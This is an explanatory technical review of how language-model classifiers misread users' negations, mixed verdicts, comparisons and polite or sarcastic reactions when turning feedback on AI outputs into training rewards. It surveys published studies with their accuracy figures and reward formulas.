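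The overall effect was small, and Truong and colleagues conclude that models mostly interpret words like "uninteresting" correctly. Accuracy was about the same on film reviews with and without such words, and fell slightly when the researchers replaced "uninteresting" with "not interesting". In criticism of AI outputs, a bias towards reading these words as negative would usually give the right label, because "unclear", "inaccurate", "incomplete" and "irrelevant" are complaints. It would give the wrong label for "flawless", "unbiased" and "uncluttered". The three models are old, and current ones probably interpret "flawless" as high praise. Rarer words are a better test, but errors on them would barely change an average over all remarks.

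Extra training on negation seems to help. Tan and Blanco further trained models to predict whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article would contain a negation. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 46.8% on a reading test about negation without this training. It scored 50.1% when the training used negative prefixes and suffixes, but only 48.3% when it used single words such as "not" and "never". Most earlier work of this kind had used only "not", "n't" and "never".

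### Negating the classifier's question

Negation can also occur in the developer's prompt to the classifier rather than in the user's remark. Asking "Is the user satisfied?" may produce a different result from asking "Is the user dissatisfied?" There is better evidence on this kind of negation, and some of it concerns AI outputs.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, had four open models answer maths, science and trivia questions, then asked each model whether its answer was correct or, in another version, incorrect. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. When the question used "incorrect", the models' verdicts had an AUROC of 0.665. AUROC fell by 0.127 on average across this condition and three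 others that swapped the meanings of the answers, for instance by making "No" mean correct.

With the negated question, the models' internal states still mostly encoded the same judgement of the answer, but the models failed to turn it into the right yes or no. Jang and colleagues compared each model's internal state on the same answer under different instructions and found that the instructions shifted it along a small number of directions. They removed these directions from a simple linear predictor that reads the internal state. The predictor then scored 0.802 with the negated question, close to the 0.815 that the unmodified version reached with the ordinary question.

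The effect also appears in models that grade images. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 600 AI-generated images, including whether each image respected requests such as "a non-wooden bench". It put the same requirements to eight automated judges in two ways, as "Is the bench wooden?", where "no" means the image meets the request, and as "Is the bench non-wooden?" Agreement with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell for all eight judges, by 1.3 to 18.8 points, when the question contained the negation. The best judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, fell from 74.3 to 66.5, and the larger InternVL3.5-38B fell from 69.5 to 52.6.

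Both experiments use short questions with a definite answer, but they involve the same task that produces a reward, judging an AI output and reporting a verdict. They also suggest an easy precaution: asking the question in its positive form and having ordinary code reverse the answer where necessary.

Models are similarly unstable on moral questions, although the highest figures are easy to misread. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. Each model had to agree or disagree with a proposal that the person "should" or "should not" do it. Four small open models appeared to endorse the action 24% of the time with "should" and 77% with "should not". A more complicated negated wording, which also mentioned the goal of the action, raised this to 100%.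 Hasan and colleagues cite the 77% and 100% figures as the rates at which open models endorse prohibited actions, which implies that the models were disobeying instructions. Elkins and Chun did not test instructions, and they say their results may not extend to them.

Elkins and Chun got the 77% by counting disagreement with "he should not rob the store" as endorsement of the robbery. The small models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" about 23% of the time, so they mostly disagreed with both wordings. They failed to process "not", but this doesn't mean they favored robbery. When people coded 198 responses from all 16 models by hand, they found that 39 of the 102 scored as endorsements had been misclassified. The estimated rate of real endorsement was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not".

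Grok 4.1 was less sensitive to wording when it reasoned before answering. The reasoning version swung by 20 percentage points across the different wordings, compared with 47 for the version without reasoning. Elkins and Chun also tried replacing the human coders with language models. GPT-4o mini matched the people's labels 81% of the time but never used the categories for declining to take a side, and GPT-5 mini sorted everything into support or opposition. A feedback classifier that did the same would give a definite label to "I'm not sure this is right", when it would be safer to give none.

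### Negation in users' reactions

The closest evidence on what users write to an assistant comes from *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026). Kongsilp trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to score users' reactions from 0 ("wrong") to 100 ("exactly right"), or to give no score. Kongsilp trained the first version on about 45,000 reactions, most from real chats. It correctly scored "No, that's not what I asked" as 0, but that remark is roughly negated praise, and a classifier that only counted "no" and "not" would also get it right. Kongsilp did not test negated criticism such as "no, nothing's wrong with it".

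Most of the errors Kongsilp found involved disapproval expressed without negative words. The same version gave 100 to "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own", from a user who had not got what they wanted. Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, classified about half of a set of polite complaints and about half of a set of sarcastic remarks as approval, even though it had written them all on request. A rule that treats negative words as disapproval would also miss many of these, so it would make errors in both directions.

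A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still misread negated criticism. Suppose that 270 of 1,000 one-sentence critiques contain a negation, in line with the rate in conversation, and that a fifth of those 270 express approval by denying a fault. (The fifth is invented, as nobody seems to have measured the real share.) A classifier that got all 54 of these wrong and everything else right would be 94.6% accurate.

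A proper test would report each kind of negation separately. It would include pairs where the label should flip, such as "the second total is wrong" and "the second total isn't wrong", and pairs where it should stay the same, such as "this is unclear" and "this isn't clear". The second kind would catch a classifier that flips the label at every "not".

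## What happens to mixed verdicts and comparisons?

A classifier could pass that test and still have no good score for "accurate but far too long". The remark is easy to understand and contains no negation, but it includes two verdicts, and a reward can record only one. Comparisons such as "B is less wrong" cause a related problem, because they rank one output against another without showing whether either is good.

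Little of the evidence is about people's criticism of AI outputs. Most studies of mixed verdicts use film reviews, peer reviews or feedback on performances, and the most detailed method for comparisons comes from robotics. The main exception uses critiques of AI outputs as training data, but a language model wrote nearly all of them.

### Three ways to score a mixed verdict

Suppose a program scores praise as +1 and a complaint as −1. If a comment contains both, the program could use only the score of the clause after "but", average the scores of the clauses, or keep a separate score for each thing the person judged.

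| Critique | Clause after "but" decides | Average | One judgement per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Accurate but far too long" | −1 | 0 | Accuracy +1, length −1 |
| "Far too long but accurate" | +1 | 0 | Accuracy +1, length −1 |
| "Short but wrong" | −1 | 0 | Accuracy −1, length +1 |
| "It's okay" | No "but", so 0 | 0 | None |

Under the "but" rule, swapping the clauses moves the reward from one end of the scale to the other, even though the answer's merits and faults are the same. This is partly defensible, since people often put the point that matters more to them last. VADER uses a softer version of the rule.

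Averaging gives the same score to an accurate but long-winded answer, a short but wrong one, and one that people neither liked nor disliked. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that people would choose the accurate answer and the wrong one equally often. That is hard to believe for a question about tax, where accuracy matters more than length.

Separate judgements distinguish these cases, but most training methods need one number per answer, so someone has to choose weights. If accuracy counts three times as much as length, the long accurate answer gets (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5 and the short wrong one gets −0.5. That order is sensible, but the user may not agree with the developer's weight of three. The first two critiques in the table also get identical judgements, so any emphasis the user gave length by mentioning it last is lost.

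### What film reviews showed about "but"

Before large language models, researchers used "A but B" sentences to test whether a sentiment classifier could handle sentence structure. A 2016 proposal was to build in a rule that the whole sentence takes the sentiment of B. In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) tested this rule on a standard set of film-review sentences, about 11% of which have this form. Results varied so much with the random starting point that the researchers averaged 100 training runs per system.

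Applying the rule to a simple network's finished predictions raised accuracy on "but" sentences from 78.7% to 83.4%. A network using ELMo, an early language model that represents each word according to its context, reached 86.5% without the rule, and adding the rule made no significant difference. ELMo apparently helped the network learn the pattern from ordinary training.

Krishna and colleagues then had nine people rate each of 447 test sentences containing "but" or a negation. The raters disagreed on many of them. For example, "Flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). When the researchers kept only the 213 sentences with nearly unanimous ratings, the ELMo network's accuracy rose from 87.6% to 93.1%, and the simple network's from 81.3% to 87.6%. Much of the apparent machine error was therefore on sentences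 where people disagreed about which half mattered more.

The "but" rule helped most when the test included these disputed sentences. It lowered average accuracy on the clearest sentences, presumably because people sometimes agree that A outweighs B. This is awkward for a developer because the rule improves agreement with labels that are close to random but gets some of the trustworthy ones wrong.

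A later test supports the rule much more strongly, but it included only sentences that fit the rule. In *Towards Symbolic XAI*, Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) used BERT to predict the sentiment of 410 film-review sentences of the form "A but B". BERT was right on 84.63% when it saw the whole sentence and on 84.39% when it saw only B, a difference of one sentence. The test used only sentences in which B matched the correct label and A had the opposite sentiment, such as "Flawed, but I loved it" labelled as positive. This excluded any sentence in which A decided the verdict. The result shows that BERT can do without A when B is sure to decide the verdict, but the test didn't measure how often B does.

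Averaging also has problems on these reviews. *SentiBERT* (Yin, Meng and Chang, 2020) gives the example "Frenetic but not really funny", where a contrast and a negation both change the polarity. Its model combines phrases according to the sentence's grammatical structure. On phrases whose two parts both had a different sentiment from the whole, the model scored about 15 percentage points higher than a version of BERT that averages its word representations.

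### Polite criticism

People who comment on a chatbot's answer often want a change, and they tend to ask for it after "but", as in "This is great, but could you make it shorter?" A program that scores the comment by the part after "but", and treats the request as a complaint, will give −1 to an answer the user called great. The same rule correctly scores "Nice clear code, but it doesn't run" as negative, whereas averaging the two parts gives far too high a score. The rule also works for "It's a bit long, but it's exactly what I needed", where the complaint comes first. Nobody seems to have counted how often each pattern occurs in criticism of AI outputs, so there is no good basis for choosing one rule for all of them.

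Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, collected feedback from 156 people and three language models on things like presentations and concerts. Each scenario gave the speaker's private opinion, from zero to three hearts, and a goal, such as being informative or kind. When the rating was low, the models commonly wrote a compliment, then "but", then a suggestion. Many training methods now use model-written critiques. If those follow the same pattern, averaging the scores of their clauses would rate some of the worst outputs too highly.

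The models also hedged and used indirect wording when the performance was good, while people did this less as their opinion improved. So "perhaps" in a model's critique is weak evidence of a hidden complaint, even if it would be decent evidence in a person's.

Academic peer review offers a larger sample of written criticism. Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, tried to predict whether more than 30,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, were accepted. Predictions from the reviewers' numerical scores were 91% accurate, but predictions from the review text reached only 81%, even with large language models. Some of this gap arises because the people who make the decision can see the scores. Reviews of rejected papers contained more positive than negative words, so a program that counted positive words would rate a typical rejected paper too favourably.

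Wen also examined the papers whose scores did not predict their outcome. A single low score seemed enough for rejection even when the average was near the borderline. The same is probably true within a critique, where one fatal fault can outweigh three compliments.

In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge sort 135 remarks from Zhao and Hawkins's data by politeness strategy. The judge matched the human labels on 70% of them. It correctly labeled all 31 blunt remarks, but only 1 of the 14 that hinted at a criticism without stating it.

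That last figure looks very poor, but the judge had less information than the labelers. They knew the speaker's private rating, so they could tell that "It was interesting" was a put-down when the speaker would have given zero hearts. The judge was given only the words, which could have been sincere. It also had to name the strategy, not just whether the remark was positive or negative, so it may have detected disapproval in some remarks it misclassified. A feedback classifier usually has only the words too, since users don't attach a private rating to their remarks.

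Hedging a criticism obscures it less than hinting at it does. The same researchers study AI agents playing Werewolf, a party game in which players accuse each other of secretly being werewolves. They had a model rewrite such accusations in different styles, and two of the researchers judged whether the meaning survived. Both thought it did in 12 of 13 hedged versions but in only 1 of 13 hints. One hint replaced an accusation with "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." The two judges often disagreed about meaning, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the gap is large. A hedge mostly makes it harder to tell how strong a criticism is, while a hint can remove the criticism from the sentence altogether, so even a better classifier would need more context to recover it.

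Models also make some avoidable mistakes. Experts quoted in *T-FIX* (2025) found a model reliable on "please" and "thank you" but too ready to count "I think" and "maybe" as politeness. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025), someone who keeps looking for reliable information and finding vague opinions says sarcastically, "Truly, what a treasure trove of knowledge!" GPT-4o mini rated the remark as polite. Another model had designed the remark to fool it, so the example shows that the error can happen, but not how often. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) found that models understood indirect requests in Korean relatively poorly, and attributed this to their reliance on literal meaning. For example, "Could you check the second total?" is literally a question, but the user who asks it has probably found a mistake.

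None of these tests measured a reward. But they fit Kongsilp's finding that a language model can mistake polite complaints for approval.

### Comparisons give a direction

"B is less wrong" is easy to use if the training method wants a preference pair, because the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the fact that B was preferred to A. It is harder to use when a classifier has to score B alone, because the comparison doesn't determine B's score. B would be preferred with a score of −3 against A's −4, or 4 against A's 3. A classifier that labels B positive because the comparison favours it will reward an answer that the user has just called wrong. "Better than your last attempt" has the same problem, with an earlier answer in the chat as the reference point.

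A user who asks for something "shorter than this" is comparing the output with one that doesn't exist yet. If the output was 800 words long, the request shows that the user's ideal length is below 800 words, but not how far below. A reward model that learns "shorter is better" will score a 20-word answer above a 400-word one. People also ask for shorter versions of answers they like, so the request isn't an overall verdict.

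Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, worked out how to learn from such remarks when the output is a robot's movement. Their method first learns what comparisons mean, and only then what a particular user wants. For the first stage they collected pairs of movements, A and B, with a sentence describing how B differs, such as "Move closer to the cube". The sentence describes the difference without recommending it. One network turns each movement into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model turns the sentence into another list, ψ, of the same length. Training minimizes

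−log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)),

which makes the sentence point in the direction from A to B. Each sentence becomes an arrow that the program can add to any movement.

In the second stage, the user watches one movement and says, for example, "move farther from the stove". The program adds the arrow to get an imaginary improved movement, φ + ψ. It then trains a reward function r as if the user had preferred the imaginary movement to the real one:

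P(improved beats original) = σ(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ)).

The remark gives a direction relative to the movement the user has just watched, so the program never has to decide whether that movement was good.

Yang and colleagues get a second kind of comparison from the same remark. Because the user mentioned the stove rather than speed or height, they also assume that moving away from the stove would help more than the changes described in other sentences drawn at random from the program's collection. In simulations, training on both comparisons worked better than using either alone. The assumption is reasonable for a robot near a hot pan, but it would be less reliable with a tactful critic who mentions a small fault and leaves out a big one.

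The method still misread about one comparison in six. On new sentences and movements, it got the direction of the comparison right 84.9% of the time in one simulated environment and 82.9% in the other, where guessing would get 50%. These errors occurred even though the sentences were simple ones that GPT-3.5 had produced from short lists of phrases such as "Move higher" and "Move lower". The method may have misread either the sentence or the movement. When the researchers left the language model unchanged and trained only the network that reads movements, accuracy fell to 76% and 73%.

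The arrows also represent strength poorly. Training pushes each one towards a length of 1, so "a little farther" and "much farther" produce steps of about the same size.

In the user study, ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person spent 20 rounds giving comparative remarks and 20 rounds choosing between two movements. On average, they rated giving remarks 23.9% higher in a survey and took 11.3% less time per round with it, including typing, partly because they watched one movement instead of two. Nine people found giving remarks time-efficient and only one found choosing time-efficient, but eight found choosing convenient, compared with six for giving remarks. Ratings of the robot's behaviour dropped between the fifth and tenth remarks, and Yang and colleagues suggest the reason may be the small sample or users becoming less lenient.

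The robot's movements differed in a few obvious ways, such as speed and distance from the pan, and the model could only handle comments about objects it had seen in training. To use a comment like "less preachy than this", the method would have to learn a direction that represents preachiness, and the experiments don't show whether it can.

### Rewarding each phrase separately

When a critique praises one passage and complains about another, a training method can give each passage its own reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, Text2Grad, on summaries, computer code and answers to open-ended questions.

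GPT-4o first writes a critique of an output and lists the phrases, or spans, that the critique supports calling good or poor. The spans must be exact quotations from the output. The researchers then train a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to produce such critiques and lists itself, and this becomes the reward model. During training of the policy, each token (a word or part of a word) gets a reward δ of +1 if it is in a good span, −1 if it is in a poor one and 0 otherwise. The basic update is

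Σ δ_t · ∇ log π(y_t),

where π(y_t) is the probability the policy gave to token t. Tokens with +1 become more likely, tokens with −1 less likely, and tokens with 0 have no direct effect. A ten-token good span and a ten-token poor span add up to zero, just as averaging would give, but the policy still learns which was which.

The comparison below includes PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using one score for the whole output. It also includes a version of Text2Grad in which GPT-4o marked the spans without first explaining its judgement.

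| Reward | Summaries: overlap with a human summary (ROUGE-L) | Code: problems solved at the first attempt | Questions: score on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score (PPO) | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| Spans, no explanation | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6 |
| Spans with explanation | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7 |

The full method did best on all three tasks. On code and questions, the spans did worse than a single score when GPT-4o hadn't first written an explanation (middle row). Splitting a verdict into parts helps only if the parts are labelled correctly. Labelling far more of the text didn't help either. When the researchers labelled tokens individually, about 70% of them got a label, including many function words, and the summary score fell to 0.196.

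Even the full reward model made many errors in locating faults. On open-ended answers, GPT-4o had marked 46% of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor, and the reward model found 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked. For code, the figures were 84% and 71%. Some of the wrongly marked tokens were neutral, so these figures don't measure how often the sign was reversed. Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than finding every fault, because a wrong sign corrupts the update, while a missed token only makes it sparser. Their argument agrees with the flipped-sign calculation for the yellow shapes.

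Some criticisms aren't about any particular phrase. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the critique objects that a summary omits a writer's fear of having a manuscript rejected. The omitted words aren't in the summary, so they can't get a reward. GPT-4o instead marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. The prompt allows this, since it counts phrases as poor if something more important could replace them, but it means that phrases are penalized for an omission. "Far too long" has the same difficulty. Every sentence in the answer may be fine, but a program that has to quote the fault will mark whichever sentences seem most expendable.

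PPO also spreads each reward to the tokens before its span, with a typical discount factor of 0.95 per token in the researchers' analysis. A token 20 places before a praised one gets about 36% of that token's reward, which could offset part of the penalty for an earlier mistake.

Only one of the reported experiments used feedback from people. When human feedback on summaries was converted to spans, the policy reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.286, almost the same as the 0.291 with GPT-4o's critiques. This is encouraging, but ROUGE-L measures the quality of the final summaries, not how often the conversion assigned praise or blame to the wrong phrase.

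More recent work also splits critiques into parts. The prompt in *EnGRICH* (Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, breaks a model's critique into single claims, preserving polarity and qualifications and keeping a comparative claim whole. For critiques from people, the closest figure to an error rate is still Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' accuracy figure for remarks about a robot's route. A comparable test on written answers would have the person who made the remark check each part by saying whether "accurate" applied to the whole answer, which passages were too long, and how much the length mattered.

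## How accurately are chat users' reactions labelled?

Chat logs contain far more criticism of AI outputs than any paid annotation project could collect, but researchers usually can't ask the people who wrote it what they meant. They mostly check a program's labels against another reader's judgement, which can also be wrong. Almost all of this evidence is about real reactions to chatbots, so it is more direct than the evidence on negation and mixed verdicts, but the best accuracy figures come from people playing a picture game.

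### Five kinds of reaction

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts users' reactions into five classes, four negative and one positive. One of the researchers looked for these reactions by hand in the first 300 multi-turn conversations of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models.

| Class | Example | Number found |
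|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you!" | 9 |

These 101 remarks came from 77 of the 223 conversations left after the researchers removed non-English and offensive ones. Praise is rare, probably because thanking a chatbot, unlike correcting it, doesn't get the user a better answer.

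Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat the clarification class as only mildly negative, between praise and the other complaints, because a user who asks for more detail probably thinks the answer was broadly right. If a developer gives all four negative classes the same reward, they will penalise an answer that made someone curious as much as one that was wrong.

To label chats automatically, the researchers gave whole conversations to Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, with a description and an example of each class. They prompted it to copy out every piece of feedback and name its class. A script then removed anything the user hadn't written. The prompt introduces all five classes, including praise, as responses to the assistant's errors, which may have biased Mixtral towards finding complaints.

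Mixtral returned 134 remarks, of which 58 (43%) matched ones marked by hand; this share is its precision. It found 58% of the hand-marked remarks, which is its recall. When a match also had to have the right class, precision fell to 28% and recall to 38%. Some confusion between classes isn't surprising, because the example for rephrasing differs from the example for correcting by about one word.

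Mixtral never confused praise with criticism among the remarks it found. The test included only nine positive remarks, so this is weak evidence that the model was better at telling praise from criticism than at recognising feedback. In one disputed case, a chatbot had explained that it was a language model and the user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification and the researcher labelled it a new question, but people also disagree about such cases.

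When a second person labelled a subset of the conversations, the two annotators' agreement on whether there was feedback had a kappa of 0.65. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from chance alone. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried removing the classes and asking Mixtral to find any text that revealed the user's satisfaction and rate it from 1 to 5. It returned 693 passages, none of which matched a hand-marked remark. Many were the user's original request, written before there was an answer to react to. Asking for a confidence rating didn't help, because more than 96% of the remarks got the top rating.

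The researchers then ran the five-class prompt on the full collection and extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback. If precision was the same as in the test, about 99,000 of these were mistakes. GPT-4 still preferred a Mistral-7B model trained on the positive feedback to the original model in 78% of comparisons. But training on randomly chosen chats gave 75%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the labels.

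### Labelling every turn

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same classes but labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. WildChat contains chats with GPT models that people used for free in return for sharing their logs. Two of the researchers labelled the same conversations for about half of the set. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or none, and 0.60 on the full set of six labels (the five classes and "no feedback").

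They then tested GPT-4o-mini with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' prompt and with a new one that included worked examples. The easy test used short excerpts, each ending in a message known to be feedback. The hard test used whole conversations, and the model had to label every turn. Precision and recall in the table are for detecting feedback of any kind.

| Test and prompt | Accuracy, two labels | Accuracy, three labels | Accuracy, six labels | Precision | Recall |
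|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, old prompt | 41.4% | 45.3% | 43.2% | 84.2% | 44.9% |
| Easy, new prompt | 81.1% | 60.2% | 47.4% | 100% | 69.2% |
| Hard, old prompt | 31.5% | 30.1% | 22.3% | 76.0% | 27.0% |
| Hard, new prompt | 41.6% | 55.4% | 49.0% | 61.1% | 35.9% |

The accuracies with two and three labels aren't directly comparable, because the tests seem to have used different mixes of messages. A model that correctly chooses "negative" from three labels has also correctly detected feedback, so accuracy on the same messages can't be lower with two labels than with three. On the hard test, it is 14 points lower. The more detailed results imply that about two-thirds of the messages in the two-label test contained feedback, compared with only about a quarter in the three-label test. Always choosing "no feedback" would have scored about 75% on the three-label test, well above GPT-4o-mini's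 55.4%.

The new prompt's 81.1% on the easy test also overstates its improvement over the old prompt. The detailed figures imply that this score includes 68 correctly labelled messages that contain no feedback, while the old prompt's score includes none. Recall is a fairer comparison, and it rose from 45% to 69%.

The precision of each label matters most if the labels will become rewards. With the new prompt on the hard test, only 30% of the messages GPT-4o-mini labelled negative were negative, and only 26% of those it labelled positive were positive. 80% of its "no feedback" labels were correct.

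Performance dropped between the two tests partly because the easy excerpts already showed where the feedback was, which is the hardest thing to work out. False alarms also matter more once ordinary messages are included. Suppose a program catches 69% of feedback and wrongly flags 20% of other messages. If every message is feedback, all of its flags are right, but if only a quarter of messages are feedback, nearly half of its flags are wrong.

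This can't explain the fall in recall from 69% to 36%, because recall is calculated only from messages that contain feedback. The longer conversations themselves were probably harder to label. The model had to keep track of many turns at once, and to tell a rephrased request from a new one, it had to compare the message with everything the user had asked for before.

Even a perfect classifier would have had to give each message a single class. Liu and colleagues found that 5 of 443 messages belonged in two, such as "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". When several negative classes applied, they kept the most informative one, in the order correction, complaint without correction, clarification, rephrasing. They state in their rules that positive and negative labels never overlap, but their example contains both praise and a request that they describe as negative. A reward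 based on either label would miss the other part of the message. They also assume that feedback is always about the latest answer, although they recognize that it may be about an earlier one.

Five in 443 is few, but people disagree much more about what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues marked feedback in 165 (92%) of the 179 WildChat follow-up messages that they break down by position. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b sort 10,000 follow-ups from the same source, and it labelled 82% neutral. A few long conversations supplied many of Liu and colleagues' messages, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, a classifier that agreed perfectly with one of these standards could score very badly on the other.

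### What the users themselves said

Asking the user is a better standard than another reader's opinion. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could recognize dissatisfaction from the user's reply to an answer. They used 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers they found dissatisfying. Of the 824 replies, 17.8% followed a marked answer.

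Their measure, AUPRC, summarizes precision at every level of recall. Ranking the messages at random would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1, a much newer model than GPT-4o-mini, was not far above that, scoring 25.9% from the user's message alone and 26.1% with two worked examples added. BERT-small, a tiny model by current standards, reached 33.1% after training on some of the conversations.

Misreading explains only part of this poor result, because the label records that the user disliked the answer, whether or not their next message expressed it. Someone who thinks "that was useless" may just type the next question, and no reader could detect the dislike from that text. Saito and colleagues also found messages with very similar content, only one of which followed an answer the user had marked as disliked.

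GPT-5.1 did worse when it also read the assistant's answer, scoring 19.9%. One example suggests why. The assistant had explained how to connect a search function to a server, and the user replied with a line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)". The line had little to do with the answer, and GPT-5.1 wrongly treated the change of subject as dissatisfaction. It did not make this mistake when it wasn't shown the answer.

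Users can also correct a chatbot without being dissatisfied. In a small Japanese dataset that the researchers collected, someone looking for a television programme replied, "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television," but had not marked the previous answer as dissatisfying. The reply corrects an error but doesn't show that the user was unhappy, so the right label depends on whether the reward is meant to measure correctness or satisfaction.

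### A game in which reading the user works

Chen, Gul and colleagues had much more success with RESPECT, their method for training a model on its users' reactions (*Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, 2024). In their task, a person and a model both see ten tangrams, abstract shapes that can look like a rabbit or a man in a hat. The person knows which three to five are the targets and describes them in free text, and the model tries to select them. If it picks the wrong one, the person might write "no that is a bird, try again".

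After each round of games, the original version of the model that played them, IDEFICS2-8B, reads the logs and labels each of the model's moves based on the person's reply. The prompt describes negative feedback as corrections and words like "no, not, undo, don't", and positive feedback as words like "good", "yes" and "correct", or simply moving on to the next stage.

One version of RESPECT turns these labels into rewards:

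| Label | Reward |
|---|---|
| Positive | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |
| Negative | −0.1 |

Training on a move then follows the gradient

c · R · ∇ log P(move),

where R is the reward and P is the probability the model now gives to the move. For positive and neutral labels, c is 1. For negative labels, c is the current probability divided by the probability when the model made the move. This matters because log P falls without limit as P approaches zero, so without c the training could keep pushing hard against a move that the model had already stopped making.

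The small negative reward also limits the damage from misreading approval as disapproval. Before c is applied, the total penalty for ten good moves wrongly labelled negative is about equal to the reward for one good move labelled correctly.

Success rose from 31% to 82% of games over six rounds in the version that trained only on moves with a positive label instead of using these rewards. After three rounds it was winning 78.7% of games, while the two versions that used the small negative reward were winning about 70%. Chen and colleagues argue that a negative label rules out one move without showing which of the many others would have been right. They also brought the original model back during the last round, and it won only 33% of games, so the improvement didn't come from people learning to give clearer instructions.

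To measure the classifier's accuracy, the researchers had workers read about 1,000 turns from each round and judge from the person's next message whether they were satisfied. More than 90% of the positive labels were acceptable, meaning that the workers judged the reaction positive or neutral. Overall accuracy was lower, but above 60%.

Most of the errors were positive reactions labelled as negative. These made up about 15% of all labels, and Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who moves on to the next target without comment. The prompt lists moving on as approval, but it also includes an instruction to lean towards negative when a remark sounds neutral, which probably contributed to the errors. Workers judged 33% to 50% of reactions to be positive, depending on the round. If the 15% came out of these, the classifier missed 30% to 45% of the positive reactions.

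The winning version's false negatives were tolerable because each one only removed a good example from the training data. False positives would have trained the model to repeat mistakes, but they were rare. The misread remarks about yellow shapes showed the same asymmetry.

Reactions in the game are easier to read than those in open chat, mainly because of how the game works rather than because of the classifier. The person has one goal, and every message either describes a shape or reacts to a selection. Taste plays no part, since each shape is either a target or not. The person can't win while a wrong shape is selected, so moving on nearly always means that the last selection was acceptable. In open chat, moving on may mean that the user has given up.

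The players were also unusual in having little reason to be tactful or sarcastic, since they were 33 paid workers who had passed quizzes on the rules and had 25 seconds to write each message. When three workers judged the same reactions, they agreed 93% of the time. For two annotators whose answers were evenly split between two options, that agreement would be a kappa of about 0.86, well above the 0.65 to 0.70 for detecting feedback in chat logs.

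Even in this setting, the model's scores were poorly calibrated when Chen and colleagues asked it to grade reactions on a finer scale of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

### Grading a user's tone

Newer systems ask for finer scores anyway. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, describe a system that helps AI agents learn from earlier tasks. When no automatic test can show whether a task succeeded, a language model reads the conversation and scores the user's satisfaction from −1 to 1. The prompt gives these reference points:

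| User's reaction | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|
| Thanks the agent, is happy, or accepts the result | +1.0 |
| Moves on neutrally to another request or topic | +0.3 |
| Gives no emotional signal | 0 |
| Asks for a correction ("no, do X instead") | −0.3 |
| Stops the agent or expresses frustration | −1.0 |

If the user leaves no feedback, the grader must infer satisfaction cautiously from the end of the conversation. Under the prompt's instructions, a follow-up question usually deserves 0, and the grader must "Never invent anger". This is a sensible precaution against the mistake GPT-5.1 made with the line of code. But the boundary between moving on to another request (0.3) and asking a neutral follow-up question (0) isn't clear.

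The satisfaction score u makes up only part of the reward. The same grader also scores how well the agent achieved the user's goal (g) and how well it worked (p), and the system combines them as

R = 0.45g + 0.30p + 0.25u.

Suppose the grader gives the agent full marks but the user is furious. The reward is 0.45 + 0.30 − 0.25, or 0.5. If the grader mislabels the fury as delight, the reward is 1. The low weight on the user's reaction limits the effect of misread tone, but it also means that a user who rightly objects to a bad answer can't outweigh a high score from the grader.

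Even with this weight, tone can do harm when the other scores are near zero. If g and p are both 0 and the user writes a polite "thanks", the reward is 0.25. The system considers any step with a value of at least 0.1 when it builds reusable procedures, so the thanks alone can get a mediocre attempt past that threshold. The reward changes the agent's stored notes and procedures rather than the language model's weights, so a mistake is at least easier to find and remove.

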